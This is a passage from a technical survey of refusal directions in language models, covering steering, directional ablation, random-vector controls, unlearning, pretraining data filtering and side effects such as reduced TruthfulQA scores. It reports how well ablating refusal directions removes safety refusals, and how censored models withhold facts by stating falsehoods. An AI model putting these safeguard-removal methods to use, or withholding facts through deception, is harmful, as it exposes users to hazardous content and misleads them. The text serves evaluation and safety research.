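Models also decline for reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (February 2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of prompts. Some sets contained requests involving crime, hate speech or other unsafe content. Others contained requests that were incomplete, asked for something the model couldn't do, or assumed that it had a body. One set contained harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Declining an incomplete request isn't strictly a refusal, since the model doesn't treat the request as harmful, but comparing the directions shows whether different ways of declining share a mechanism.

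The directions were distinct. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were nearly perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for replies about missing information or ability. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' earlier finding that refusal directions were similar across categories of harm, because Joad and colleagues covered a much wider range of reasons for declining.

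A similarity of 0.5 is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it seems. Most of the directions use the same harmless prompts as their baseline, so they have the form $r_i = \mu_i - \mu_0$, where $\mu_i$ is the average activation on one set of prompts and $\mu_0$ is the average on the harmless ones. If the averages, measured from a common centre, were equally long and at right angles to each other, any two of the differences would still have a cosine similarity of exactly 0.5. The real averages may not fit this arrangement, but the shared baseline probably raises the similarities.

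Joad and colleagues then added each direction while the models answered 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. They had chosen the prompts so that each unedited model refused half of each group. In Gemma, all 11 directions raised refusal to at least 92% in both groups, but the style of the replies varied. The direction from prompts that assumed the model had a body led it to stress that it wasn't human, while the one from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

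The researchers describe this as one control knob that any of the directions can turn. However, they had chosen steering strengths that produced refusal rates of at least 90%, and rates that close to 100% cannot differ much. The direction for incomplete requests was an exception. It raised refusal of harmful prompts to only 65% in Llama 3 8B and had no effect on it in Qwen 7B.

The directions differed more when ablated. On a common pool of harmful prompts that the models normally refused, ablating the best single direction stopped 74% of refusals in Qwen, 39% in Llama and 14% in Gemma. Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets stopped 87%, 70% and 81%. The general safety direction, the closest to Arditi and colleagues' original, stopped only 2% to 14%. That is hard to reconcile with Arditi and colleagues' near-total suppression of refusals in the same Llama model, and with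 Joad and colleagues' own finding that ablating this direction removed most safety refusals in other tests. Different prompts may explain part of the gap.

The researchers looked for shared parts using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A small group of features was active across the different kinds of refusal. Many others appeared in only one or a few kinds and matched particular subjects or styles, such as disclaimers about legal advice. Steering with the refusal features of any one set raised refusal, while randomly chosen features had much weaker and less regular effects.

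### How many directions can produce one behaviour

An invented example shows how these results can fit together. Suppose the residual stream has three numbers and the model refuses whenever the sum of the first two exceeds 2.5. The model answers a harmless prompt at $(1,1,1)$, where the sum is 2, and refuses a harmful one at $(3,3,1)$, where the sum is 6. Let $v_1 = (1,0,0)$ and $v_2 = (0,1,0)$, two directions at right angles.

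| Edit | Result | Score | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add $v_1$ to the harmless prompt | (2, 1, 1) | 3 | Refuses |
| Add $v_2$ to the harmless prompt | (1, 2, 1) | 3 | Refuses |
| Ablate $v_1$ from the harmful prompt | (0, 3, 1) | 3 | Refuses |
| Ablate $v_2$ from the harmful prompt | (3, 0, 1) | 3 | Refuses |
| Ablate the mixed direction $(1,1,0)$ from the harmful prompt | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | Answers |

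The two directions are orthogonal, yet adding either one, or any combination of them with positive weights, causes refusal. Ablating only one doesn't stop refusal because the other keeps the score above the threshold. Ablating the mixed direction does stop it, much as ablating Joad and colleagues' mixed direction did.

In this example, the model computes its decision from a single combination of numbers, but many directions can change that combination. A model could therefore have a cone of refusal directions and still make one final decision. The representationally independent directions are harder to explain this way, because Wollschläger and colleagues chose them to have little effect on one another throughout the network. These directions suggest that real models have several partly separate routes to refusal.

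### What a steering vector changes inside the network

In April 2026, Cheng and colleagues traced how steering vectors cause or suppress refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. Part of the effect passes through attention heads, the units that move information between token positions. A head computes a weighted average of information from the current and earlier positions:

$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} A_{ts} W h_s, \qquad \sum_{s \le t} A_{ts} = 1$$

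The attention weights $A_{ts}$ set how much each position contributes, and the matrix $W$ determines what the head copies from it. If a researcher adds the vector $v$ at every position and leaves the attention weights unchanged, the output becomes

$$\sum_{s \le t} A_{ts} W(h_s + v) = o_t + Wv$$

Because the attention weights sum to one, the extra term $Wv$ is the same however the head distributes its attention. (A real model also rescales activations before this step, which changes the size of the term.) The vector could still affect refusal indirectly by changing the attention weights. To test this, Cheng and colleagues steered the models while holding every attention weight at its unsteered value, which reduced the effect on refusal by only 8.83% on average. Holding the copied values fixed instead reduced it by 64%. Steering therefore affects refusal mainly by changing the values that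 heads copy, and only slightly by changing their attention weights.

Steering worked only partly through attention. Removing just the direct term $Wv$ weakened steering by 47%, and removing the vector's direct effect on the feed-forward networks weakened it by 45%. Cheng and colleagues examined the feed-forward route in less detail.

Their study also offers an explanation for why different directions can have similar effects. In the two smaller models, they compared the difference-in-means vector with two others that they had trained to control refusal. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but they acted through largely the same connections. About a tenth of the connections after the edited layer were enough to reproduce 85% of the steering effect, measured by how far it shifted the model's next-token predictions. Connections identified for one vector also reproduced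 most of the effect of another, whereas random sets twice as large reproduced less than 10%.

The study makes it more plausible that Joad and colleagues' 11 directions share a pathway, but it doesn't show that they do, because all three of its vectors entered the network at the same layer and none came from a particular kind of refusal.

### How training affects the number of dimensions

Refusals can take up more or fewer dimensions depending on how developers train the model. Labunets linked repetitive refusal openings to a concentrated refusal signal in OLMo-2 1B. That comparison used different prompts for each level of variety in the openings, so the prompts could have caused part of the difference.

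In a controlled experiment, Labunets trained copies of the model to decline the same 40 harmless chemistry questions, with each copy's refusals starting with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different opening words. Labunets then compared the first saved version of each copy that refused at least 60% of the questions. With more varied openings, the refusals spread over more dimensions, and ablating one direction removed fewer refusals.

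Labunets also compared published versions of OLMo-2 from successive stages of training. Ablation had almost no effect on the pretrained model, which rarely refused. The model had a working refusal direction after the first stage of training on sample conversations. After later stages, the direction had barely changed, but ablating it removed more refusals, so the model's dependence on it had grown.

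Labunets acknowledges that varied openings are unlikely to be a complete defence. The experiments tested only single-direction ablation, and Winninger's results show that ablating several directions can succeed where ablating one fails.

### What random vectors do to refusal

All of these studies use changes in refusal to judge what a direction does, but refusal can also fall when an edit simply disturbs the model. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added 1,000 random vectors, one at a time, to models answering JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests. Compliance rose from 0% to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model and the type of request. It averaged 17% in Llama 3 8B and 10% in Qwen2.5 7B. The judge counted incoherent replies as safe, so gibberish does not explain the increase. The version published at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference gives a lower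 range of 1% to 13%.

The random vectors probably did not work by pointing along the refusal direction. In $d$ dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or about 0.016 for Llama 3 8B's 4,096 dimensions. The vectors' length probably mattered more, since they were between three-quarters and twice as long as a typical activation.

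Smaller random vectors often have no measurable effect. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), three random directions did not change the models' answers at a strength below the length of the activation. At a much greater strength, one of the three broke many refusals, and 16 of 30 replies became wrong answers. The researchers therefore used the lower range for their main experiments.

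Arditi and colleagues' main result is that ablation removed nearly all refusal, an effect too large to attribute to a random disturbance. Smaller effects are harder to attribute to the direction itself. If steering along a supposed refusal direction raises compliance by ten percentage points, a random vector of the same length might raise it just as much.

### Controls for a refusal direction

The most basic control for adding a vector is to add several random vectors of the same length at the same layers and positions, then score the replies with the same grader. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a test of this kind for a direction linked to admitting ignorance. Random directions caused no clear systematic change at strengths where the chosen direction had an effect.

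Random directions are a weaker control for ablation because ablating one typically removes only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of an activation's length, or under 2% in a model with 4,096 dimensions. Ablating a refusal direction may remove much more. Winninger ablated up to ten random directions in Qwen3 8B and 14B without changing their refusal rates. This shows that not every ablation reduces refusal, but removing an equally large component in another direction might still do so. Even small changes can matter, since random ablation raised harmful compliance from 22% to 45% in the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B.

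A stricter control uses directions that have a meaning but no obvious connection to refusal. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), a study of political censorship in language models, included sentiment and formality directions as well as random ones among its ablation controls. Such directions can have large effects on refusal. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), steering Qwen 14B towards "self-awareness" raised its compliance with harmful requests from 4% to 42%. A researcher who had compared this direction only with random vectors might have mistaken it for a refusal direction.

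Researchers can also shuffle the harmful and harmless labels before computing the direction. The resulting direction should not affect refusal. If it does, the effect comes from something other than the difference between the two groups. It also helps to test whether the original direction can induce refusal as well as suppress it, because disturbing a model's activations can stop it from refusing but is much less likely to make it politely decline harmless requests in coherent sentences.

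Finally, the edit should not change unrelated behaviour. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* ablated the refusal direction and gave the model hazardous-knowledge questions in open-ended and multiple-choice formats. Ablation made the model less likely to begin a refusal on open-ended questions it had often declined, but hardly changed the probability of the correct letter on multiple-choice questions. An edit that worked by disrupting the model in general would likely have lowered that probability too.

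## Whether a refusing model still holds the knowledge

Removing refusal can only bring out knowledge a model already has. A model may fail to answer a hazardous question because its developer trained it to withhold the answer, tried to erase the answer after pretraining, or kept the relevant documents out of the training data. The model might give the same refusal in all three cases, but its answers should differ once someone suppresses refusal or trains it further.

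Machine unlearning means erasing knowledge a model has already learned. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) counts it as successful if the model behaves like one retrained from scratch without the documents to be forgotten. Data filtering removes those documents before pretraining.

### What each case predicts

Suppose a model refuses a share $r$ of some open-ended questions and correctly answers a share $a$ of the rest. If someone removes its refusal and changes nothing else, its overall accuracy becomes

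$$A = (1-r)\,a + r\,b$$

where $b$ is its accuracy on the questions it used to refuse. If the model was withholding answers, $b$ should be close to $a$, as long as the two groups of questions are equally hard. If it never learned the material, $b$ should be close to zero, because an open-ended question leaves little room for a lucky guess.

A model that refuses 40% of the questions and answers half of the rest correctly has an accuracy of 30%. Removing refusal would reduce the refusal rate to zero whether or not the model could answer the refused questions correctly. Accuracy would rise to 50% if it could answer half of them correctly and stay at 30% if it could answer none.

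An unlearned model should also gain little, because removing refusal doesn't reverse the unlearning. Unlike a filtered model, though, it may regain the knowledge after a small amount of further training if traces remain in the weights, even if the training text is unrelated to the subject.

| Test | Withheld by refusal | Suppressed by unlearning | Never learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, no edit | Well above guessing | Near guessing | Near guessing |
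| Open-ended questions after refusal is removed | Correct answers appear | Mostly wrong or invented answers | Mostly wrong or invented answers |
| Brief training on unrelated text | Multiple-choice accuracy stays high | Accuracy often returns | Accuracy stays low |
| Training on the subject itself | Little left to recover | Fast recovery | Slower, since the model has to learn the material |

### The same questions with and without options

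Epifantsev and colleagues estimated something close to $b$ without removing refusal. In their November 2026 experiment, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice WMDP questions about as accurately when they had refused the open-ended version as when they had not. The researchers grouped Llama's questions by whether it refused the open-ended version in zero, one to five, or at least six of ten runs. Qwen refused only 1.3% of the time, compared with 10% for Llama, so they divided its questions into those it had refused and those it had never refused.

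In several subject areas, Llama did at least as well on the questions it usually refused as on those it never refused. But some of this accuracy may come from shortcuts rather than knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with the 25% expected from guessing at random. Qwen chose the right letter on 40 of the 67 questions it had refused, or 60%. Shortcuts alone probably can't explain that, although the sample is small and isn't limited to biology.

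The researchers also used a tuned lens, a tool that turns the activations at each layer into a prediction of the next token. In Llama, the probability of the correct letter rose sharply between layers 15 and 18, whether or not the model refused the open-ended version of the question. In the open-ended format, the token that usually opens a refusal gained probability gradually from about layer 11, with a larger gain on questions Llama usually refused. Qwen followed a similar pattern at later layers. When a model only has to choose a letter, it seems to retrieve the answer to a refused question much as it retrieves any other answer.

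The activations also differed between formats. The researchers measured the activations' cosine similarity to Llama's refusal direction at the layer where that direction was clearest.

| Prompts given to Llama 3.1 8B | Cosine with the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Harmless comparison prompts | about 0.03 |
| Usually refused questions, multiple choice | 0.035 to 0.038 |
| The same questions, open-ended | 0.11 to 0.12 |
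| Harmful comparison prompts | about 0.34 |

The multiple-choice activations aligned with the refusal direction about a third as strongly as the open-ended ones, close to the level for harmless prompts. In Qwen, the cosines for both formats were near zero, so the evidence from that model is only suggestive.

Llama's low cosine on multiple-choice questions also weakens the earlier evidence that the direction carries a signal about refusing and not the answer itself. That evidence came from a control in which removing the direction left Llama's choice of letter essentially unchanged. At a cosine of 0.035, ablation changes an activation by only 3.5% of its length, which is unlikely to disturb an answer. A harder test would ablate the direction on open-ended questions and grade the replies. On those questions, the researchers measured only how likely Llama was to begin a refusal.

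To test whether choosing a letter suppresses refusal, they also switched off the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters, using questions that Llama usually refused but got right when it had options. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, while that of the token that opens a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads from the same layers changed little.

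Part of that rise could be arithmetic. Token probabilities sum to one, so lowering the probabilities of the answer letters raises the total for all other tokens. Ablating random heads doesn't control for this because it didn't lower the letters' probabilities. The result also did not carry over to Qwen, where the ablation mostly didn't suppress the correct letter and refusal did not return.

The instruction to reply with a single letter mattered more than the options. With the options but not the instruction, Llama still gave the refusal-opening token a probability of about 0.5 on these questions. Adding the instruction cut that probability to about 0.05. A multiple-choice test without the instruction may therefore measure a mixture of knowledge and refusal.

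### What ablation leaves in place

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, removed a refusal direction from the weights of three models and checked what else changed, partly with 48 forced-choice questions about right and wrong.

| Model | Refusal before | Refusal after | Moral judgment before | Moral judgment after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 57.5% | 0% | 75% | 79% |
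| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 0% | 87.5% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 47.5% | 75% | 60.4% |

Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes, linear classifiers that detect moral content from a model's activations. The probes were 100% accurate in all three models before and after ablation, so the ablated models still represented the moral content of their input.

Perfect probe scores can mislead. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Greg Frank trained similar probes on 48 prompts and reached 100% accuracy on the training data even with shuffled labels, because so few points are easy to separate in thousands of dimensions. Reblitz-Richardson avoided that problem by testing on separate data, but a perfect score can still hide a partial loss of knowledge.

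None of these checks tested factual knowledge. A model needs only one broad distinction to tell a moral scenario from a neutral one, but it may need a particular name or quantity to answer a chemistry question, so it could pass every moral probe and still give the wrong reagent.

OLMo-3, whose developer Ai2 publishes versions from many stages of training, offers some indirect support for the idea that models learn to refuse without losing earlier knowledge. Reblitz-Richardson found that the model's moral directions had almost settled by the end of pretraining, with a cosine similarity of 0.999 to their final pretraining form. Post-training then rotated them by about 40 degrees but otherwise left them unchanged. The refusal direction in the finished model had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to its counterpart in the pretrained model, so post-training had built most of it. If factual knowledge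 behaves like moral content, removing the refusal direction should leave that knowledge largely intact.

Ablation does not always leave a model's other abilities intact. After ablation, Llama answered seven fewer of 48 moral judgment questions correctly, while ablating random directions of the same size left its accuracy at about 75%. At half strength, it answered four fewer correctly, and its refusal rate was still 90%. If a model gives wrong answers after ablation, the edit may have caused some of them.

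Ablation can also fail. In GPT-OSS-20B, one of OpenAI's open models, ablating the best usable direction reversed only 4% of refusals. Ablating another removed 88%, but only by making the text incoherent. In a test on OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from the activations at a single layer instead of from the weights. The model then refused 78 of 100 harmful requests, up from 62. Some refusals survive because the edit was unsuitable, so an evaluator can't treat a remaining refusal as evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

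The GPT-OSS result is especially hard to interpret because OpenAI filtered dangerous material from that model's training data. Its refusals could hide either real knowledge or gaps left by the filter, and single-direction ablation can't show which.

### Questions with harmless answers

Testing whether ablation brings out true answers requires grading open-ended replies against known facts. This is difficult to do publicly for weapons questions. It is easier for topics that Chinese models censor for political reasons, because the correct answers are harmless and anyone can check them.

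In March 2026 Frank ablated a "political-sensitivity" direction in four models. The direction was the difference between the average activations on 24 politically sensitive prompts and on 24 matched controls. Human coders then classified the answers. The table shows the results together for GLM-4 9B, DeepSeek-R1 7B and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, a Western model used for comparison.

| Type of answer | Three models, unedited | Three models, political direction ablated | Qwen3-8B, political direction ablated |
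|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 46.9% | 53.1% | 1% |
| Partly factual | 15.6% | 21.9% | 0% |
| Evasive | 18.8% | 12.5% | 1% |
| Fabricated, including generic filler | 15.6% | 12.5% | 72% |
| Substituting a different event | 0% | 0% | 39% |

Frank concludes that the first three models answer the question once the censorship is gone. Their answers stayed on the right events, but accuracy rose only from 15 correct answers out of 32 to 17. There was also little refusal to remove, because the unedited models had refused only five, two and three times respectively on a related set of 48 prompts. These results show that ablation did not make the models invent events, but they are weak evidence that it released hidden knowledge.

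Qwen3-8B, by contrast, wrote about Pearl Harbor when asked about the Tiananmen protests, and replaced Mao's Hundred Flowers campaign with the Battle of Waterloo. Frank attributes these errors to entanglement, meaning that Qwen represents an event's political sensitivity and the facts about it along the same direction, so removing the sensitivity also damages the facts.

The strength of the edit may also have contributed. Frank used

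$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$$

with $\alpha$ between 2 and 20 in Qwen3-8B. Ordinary directional ablation corresponds to $\alpha = 1$. If the original component along $\hat v$ is $c$, the new one is $(1-\alpha)c$, so at $\alpha = 8$ the edit leaves a component seven times as large as the original and pointing the opposite way. As with the ablations that overshot the harmless level, the activation may end up somewhere the model rarely encounters.

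Ablating a safety-refusal direction in Qwen3-8B produced no substituted events, which gives Frank's explanation some support. But the size of each push depends on $c$, which may differ between the two directions, so the comparison doesn't rule out that strength caused the difference. The safety edit also produced no accurate answers. Of the 48 answers, 13% were partly factual and 35% were still refusals.

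Changing the language of the question showed more clearly that a model can withhold knowledge. GLM-Z1 9B, a reasoning model from Zhipu, answered all 32 sensitive prompts accurately and in detail in English. When Frank asked in Chinese, it refused prompts about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. Nobody had edited the model between the two tests, so it must have contained at least some of the information it withheld in Chinese.

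In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden knowledge in two other Qwen3 models. They wrote 90 questions on censored topics and compiled more than 1,500 facts that good answers might include. An uncensored model, GPT-4.1-mini, supplied the facts, and another model verified them. Each Qwen model then answered every question ten times, and an automated grader noted which facts each answer included or contradicted.

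In the smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the ten answers together recovered 26% of the facts. After the researchers trained it on examples of general honesty unrelated to the censored topics, it recovered 73%. The training examples contained none of the missing facts, and the best results came from data that the censored models had helped to generate, so a Western model was unlikely to have supplied the knowledge. The model must have known most of these facts before this training.

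Casademunt and colleagues also tested versions of both models with refusal ablated. They expected ablation to work well on questions that a model always refuses, but they had favoured questions that drew both true and false answers. On that set, ablation was not among the most reliable techniques for increasing truthful answers, and no technique eliminated falsehoods.

A model can therefore withhold a fact by stating something false, and removing refusal doesn't necessarily stop this. Alibaba's later Qwen3.5 models are an extreme case. Frank found that two of them refused none of 16 sensitive Chinese prompts, yet an automated judge gave their answers the highest possible score for propaganda. The models had no refusal left to remove, but their answers still weren't what they would say without constraints.

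Developers usually train models to refuse weapons questions rather than answer them falsely, so a false answer is more likely to reflect ignorance than deception. Even so, a wrong answer from a refusal-ablated model has at least three possible causes: missing knowledge, damage from the edit, and a trained tendency to mislead.

### Knowledge suppressed by unlearning

Unlearning often changes how a model processes a subject without removing the individual facts. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) describes a common method called RMU, which trains a model so that text on the unwanted subject produces activations close to a random vector, while activations for other text stay roughly the same. Later layers can then no longer use what earlier layers retrieved, even if the facts are still in the weights.

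Researchers often judge unlearning by multiple-choice accuracy. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) defines the ideal unlearned model as one that scores 25% on WMDP, the same as random guessing, with its general MMLU accuracy unchanged. This separates unlearning from refusal, since a model that merely refuses keeps its multiple-choice accuracy. A low WMDP score isn't enough by itself, because some methods in the comparison reached almost 25% but also reduced MMLU accuracy substantially, which means they had damaged the model more generally.

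Even a selective drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the facts are gone. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes an edit to the activations of Zephyr 7B, an open chat model, that cut its accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, while MMLU accuracy barely changed, from 58.9% to about 58%. The edit left the weights untouched, so the model still contained the same knowledge, and turning the edit off would restore its original score.

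Epifantsev and colleagues note that in 2024 Łucki and colleagues recovered knowledge that unlearning had supposedly erased, using two tools for examining and editing activations. The logit lens reads a prediction from a middle layer before later layers can change it. Orthogonalization removes a direction from the model, much as refusal ablation does. An unlearned model, like a refusing one, can thus keep its knowledge intact behind an added obstacle, although removing the refusal direction would not necessarily remove that obstacle.

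Fine-tuning can also restore the knowledge. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), earlier studies found that a few hundred training steps were enough to restore an unlearned ability at negligible cost. If the training text covers the subject, it is hard to tell whether fine-tuning recovered the facts or taught them again. Fine-tuning on unrelated text avoids this ambiguity. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* reports that harmless fine-tuning tends to restore forgotten content in an unlearned model, whereas a model retrained without that content should not recover it.

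O'Brien and colleagues ran this comparison on biology knowledge. They trained some models on filtered data and applied circuit breaking to others. Circuit breaking is a form of suppression that trains a model so that its activations on harmful text are at right angles to the original ones. They then fine-tuned both kinds of model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The circuit-broken models' hazardous-biology scores quickly rose again. The filtered models' scores did not change, as one would expect if they had never learned the material.

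*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) describes an unlearning procedure that also stops a model from refusing harmful instructions. The resulting model would presumably attempt hazardous questions it no longer has the knowledge to answer, so a test that only counted refusals would rate it as more dangerous than the original.

### Knowledge the model never learned

For their main experiments, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They used a keyword list to flag documents that might contain hazardous biology. In the strictest version, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining collection. In another, they ran flagged documents through a classifier during the last stage of training and kept those it labeled harmless.

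The researchers did not rely on the standard WMDP biology test because a model can get some questions right by picking the longest answer. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also used a version with 1,076 questions that did not present the options side by side, and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately. The filtered models scored at about chance on this version and had no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

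The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models were still resistant to this training after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the post-training safeguards had lasted.

Two other results show how multiple-choice scores can rise without new knowledge. Editing the filtered models' activations raised their multiple-choice scores but had little effect when the models had to judge each answer separately. Training the models on deliberately false biology also often raised their scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that in both cases the models had become better at exploiting patterns in the questions. Evaluators who steer a model and then test it with multiple choice could mistake the same effect for hidden knowledge.

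The filtered models had no formal instruction tuning, so O'Brien and colleagues could not test the effect of removing refusal from them. Judging by their results, a filtered model that was trained to refuse and then had its refusal ablated should mostly fabricate answers or abstain when asked about the filtered subject.

Glarou and Jaggi found that filtered models could recover far more quickly. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, removed the most heavily medical documents from the training data, and trained models of up to about a billion parameters on the rest. They then counted how many tokens of medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

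| Method, in the largest model | Medical tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million |
| The same filtering, followed by RMU | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual medical tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents and suppressing medicine during pretraining | 2.09 million |

The last method, DETER, alternates ordinary training with occasional steps that make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. It required about 20 times as much fine-tuning as filtering alone. It had little effect on general text but made the model somewhat worse at biology, the most closely related subject.

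The gap between 0.10 million tokens here and 300 million in *Deep Ignorance* probably has much to do with how each project measured success. A hundred thousand tokens, about the length of a novel, is far too little to teach a model medicine, but it may be enough to teach the vocabulary and style of medical abstracts, which also make the text easier to predict. Glarou and Jaggi found signs of this difference between predicting medical text and knowing medicine. Their suppressed model eventually predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered one, but even after further fine-tuning it remained worse on medical questions than the model trained with document filtering alone. The two projects also differed in subject and model size.

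Filters are imperfect, so a model trained on filtered data may still learn some of what the filter was meant to remove. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted material often appears inside otherwise harmless documents. Filtering by whole documents therefore either discards good text or leaves some of the hazardous material in. According to the same paper, most leading developers do at least basic filtering, and an ability is extremely hard to remove once a pretrained model has it.

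Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked models each one with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. So a filtered model that lacks a fact, and fails every test of whether it knows it, can still explain it correctly to someone who pastes in the right paper.

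## What else changes when refusal is steered or removed

Removing refusal shows what a model knows only if the edit changes nothing else about the model. Otherwise, the edit may have caused a wrong answer, or the confident tone of a right one. It may change the model's accuracy on questions unrelated to harm, the style of its answers (their length, optimism or hedging), or related safety behaviour, such as resistance to jailbreaks. Any of these can change without the others, so a test for one may miss changes in the other two.

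### General test scores

Arditi and colleagues ran standard tests on their 13 models before and after building the ablation into the weights. The tests included MMLU, TruthfulQA, ARC (multiple-choice science questions) and GSM8K (school-level maths word problems). The table shows how many percentage points the largest model in each family gained or lost.

| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
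|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

Scores on the first three tests changed little, some rising and some falling. TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points and by 3.2 on average. The test has 817 questions, so a single score has a standard error of up to 1.7 points. Chance could explain some of the smaller drops, but it is very unlikely to explain a drop in every model. Qwen 7B, one of the smaller models, also lost general ability, falling by 2.0 points on MMLU and by 6.3 on GSM8K, from 48.1% to 41.8%.

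The edit may seem to have fewer side effects than such edits usually do, because the researchers had already rejected directions that noticeably changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts. They also ran the tests without the models' usual chat formatting, following the practice of a public leaderboard. Zhao and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B refused far less when part of that formatting was missing, so the side effects in ordinary chat could be larger or smaller than these scores suggest.

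A finer check measures how well the edited model predicts replies that the original model wrote to harmless instructions. For a reply with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i)$$

and $e^{-L}$ is the probability the model typically gives each token (the geometric mean). For Llama 3 8B, this was 82% before the edit and 81% after ablation. It was 64% after subtracting the refusal vector and 76% after fine-tuning on examples of harmful compliance. Ablation was the gentlest of the three by this measure. However, the loss averages over every token, so it would barely register a change in a few decisive words, such as "no" becoming "yes".

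### Why TruthfulQA scores fall

Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA covers subjects close to those that models refuse, including misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies. One question asks why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original Llama 3 8B objected to the premise, saying there was no conclusive evidence for it. The edited model also said there was no definitive proof, but then suggested reasons for a cover-up. Earlier researchers also saw TruthfulQA scores fall after removing safeguards by fine-tuning, which suggests that the drop comes from losing refusal and is not specific to ablation.

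On this explanation, the model can still recall the facts but is now less likely to contradict the user. Another possibility is that the edit damages factual recall. The nearly unchanged MMLU scores are evidence against this, but they don't rule it out. TruthfulQA sets the right answer against a popular falsehood, and a small disturbance may be enough to change the result when a model was nearly as likely to give either answer. Even the unedited models scored only between 42% and 62%.

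The refusal direction might also overlap with a direction along which the model represents truth. If the two have a cosine similarity of $c$, ablating one shortens the signal along the other to $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ of its original length. An overlap of 0.2 would weaken the truth signal by only 2%, and an overlap of 0.5 would weaken it by 13%. Arditi and colleagues did not report the overlap, but it would have to be large to explain much of the drop by itself.

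To choose between these explanations, researchers could use probes to test whether the model's activations still distinguish true statements from false ones after the edit. If they do, but the answers get worse, the model has kept the information and is using it differently. Reblitz-Richardson saw this pattern with moral questions in Llama 3.1 8B, where the probes remained perfectly accurate after ablation.

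The UFO example also matters for capability tests. If a question contains a mistake, a refusal-ablated model may accept the mistake where the original model would have corrected it.

### Decisions with nothing to refuse

Most benchmarks measure ability, so they can miss a change in attitude. Arditi and colleagues' preliminary experiments suggested that ablation did not alter a model's chat personality. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) looked for changes in attitude in a task that gave the models no reason to refuse.

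Each model played the research director of an investment fund. It read briefs from four analysts and the transcript of a debate, then predicted whether a company's shares would rise or fall. It also stated its confidence from 0 to 1 and wrote a one-sentence criticism of its decision. The task covered 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks, with five decisions per company each week, or 5,400 decisions per model. Short-term share prices are close to unpredictable, so a consistent difference between two models reflects the models' inclinations more than their skill.

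Fafuła compared Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B with versions that a community developer had edited to remove refusal. The unedited models never refused in their 10,800 decisions. The edited versions differed from the originals as follows.

| Measure | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions predicting a rise | up 12.2 points | up 7.4 points |
| Length of the self-criticism | up 4.0 words | up 7.4 words |
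| Uncertainty words per 100 words of self-criticism | 3.68 to 2.73 | 3.46 to 1.29 |
| Concessive words, such as "although", per 100 words | 0.79 to 2.18 | 1.29 to 2.28 |
| Average stated confidence | down 0.008 | up 0.109 |

The evidence is strongest for the rise in optimism, because Fafuła registered that prediction before collecting the data. Both versions of each model read the same material, so a rising market cannot explain the difference. In weeks when the market fell, the difference was still 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen.

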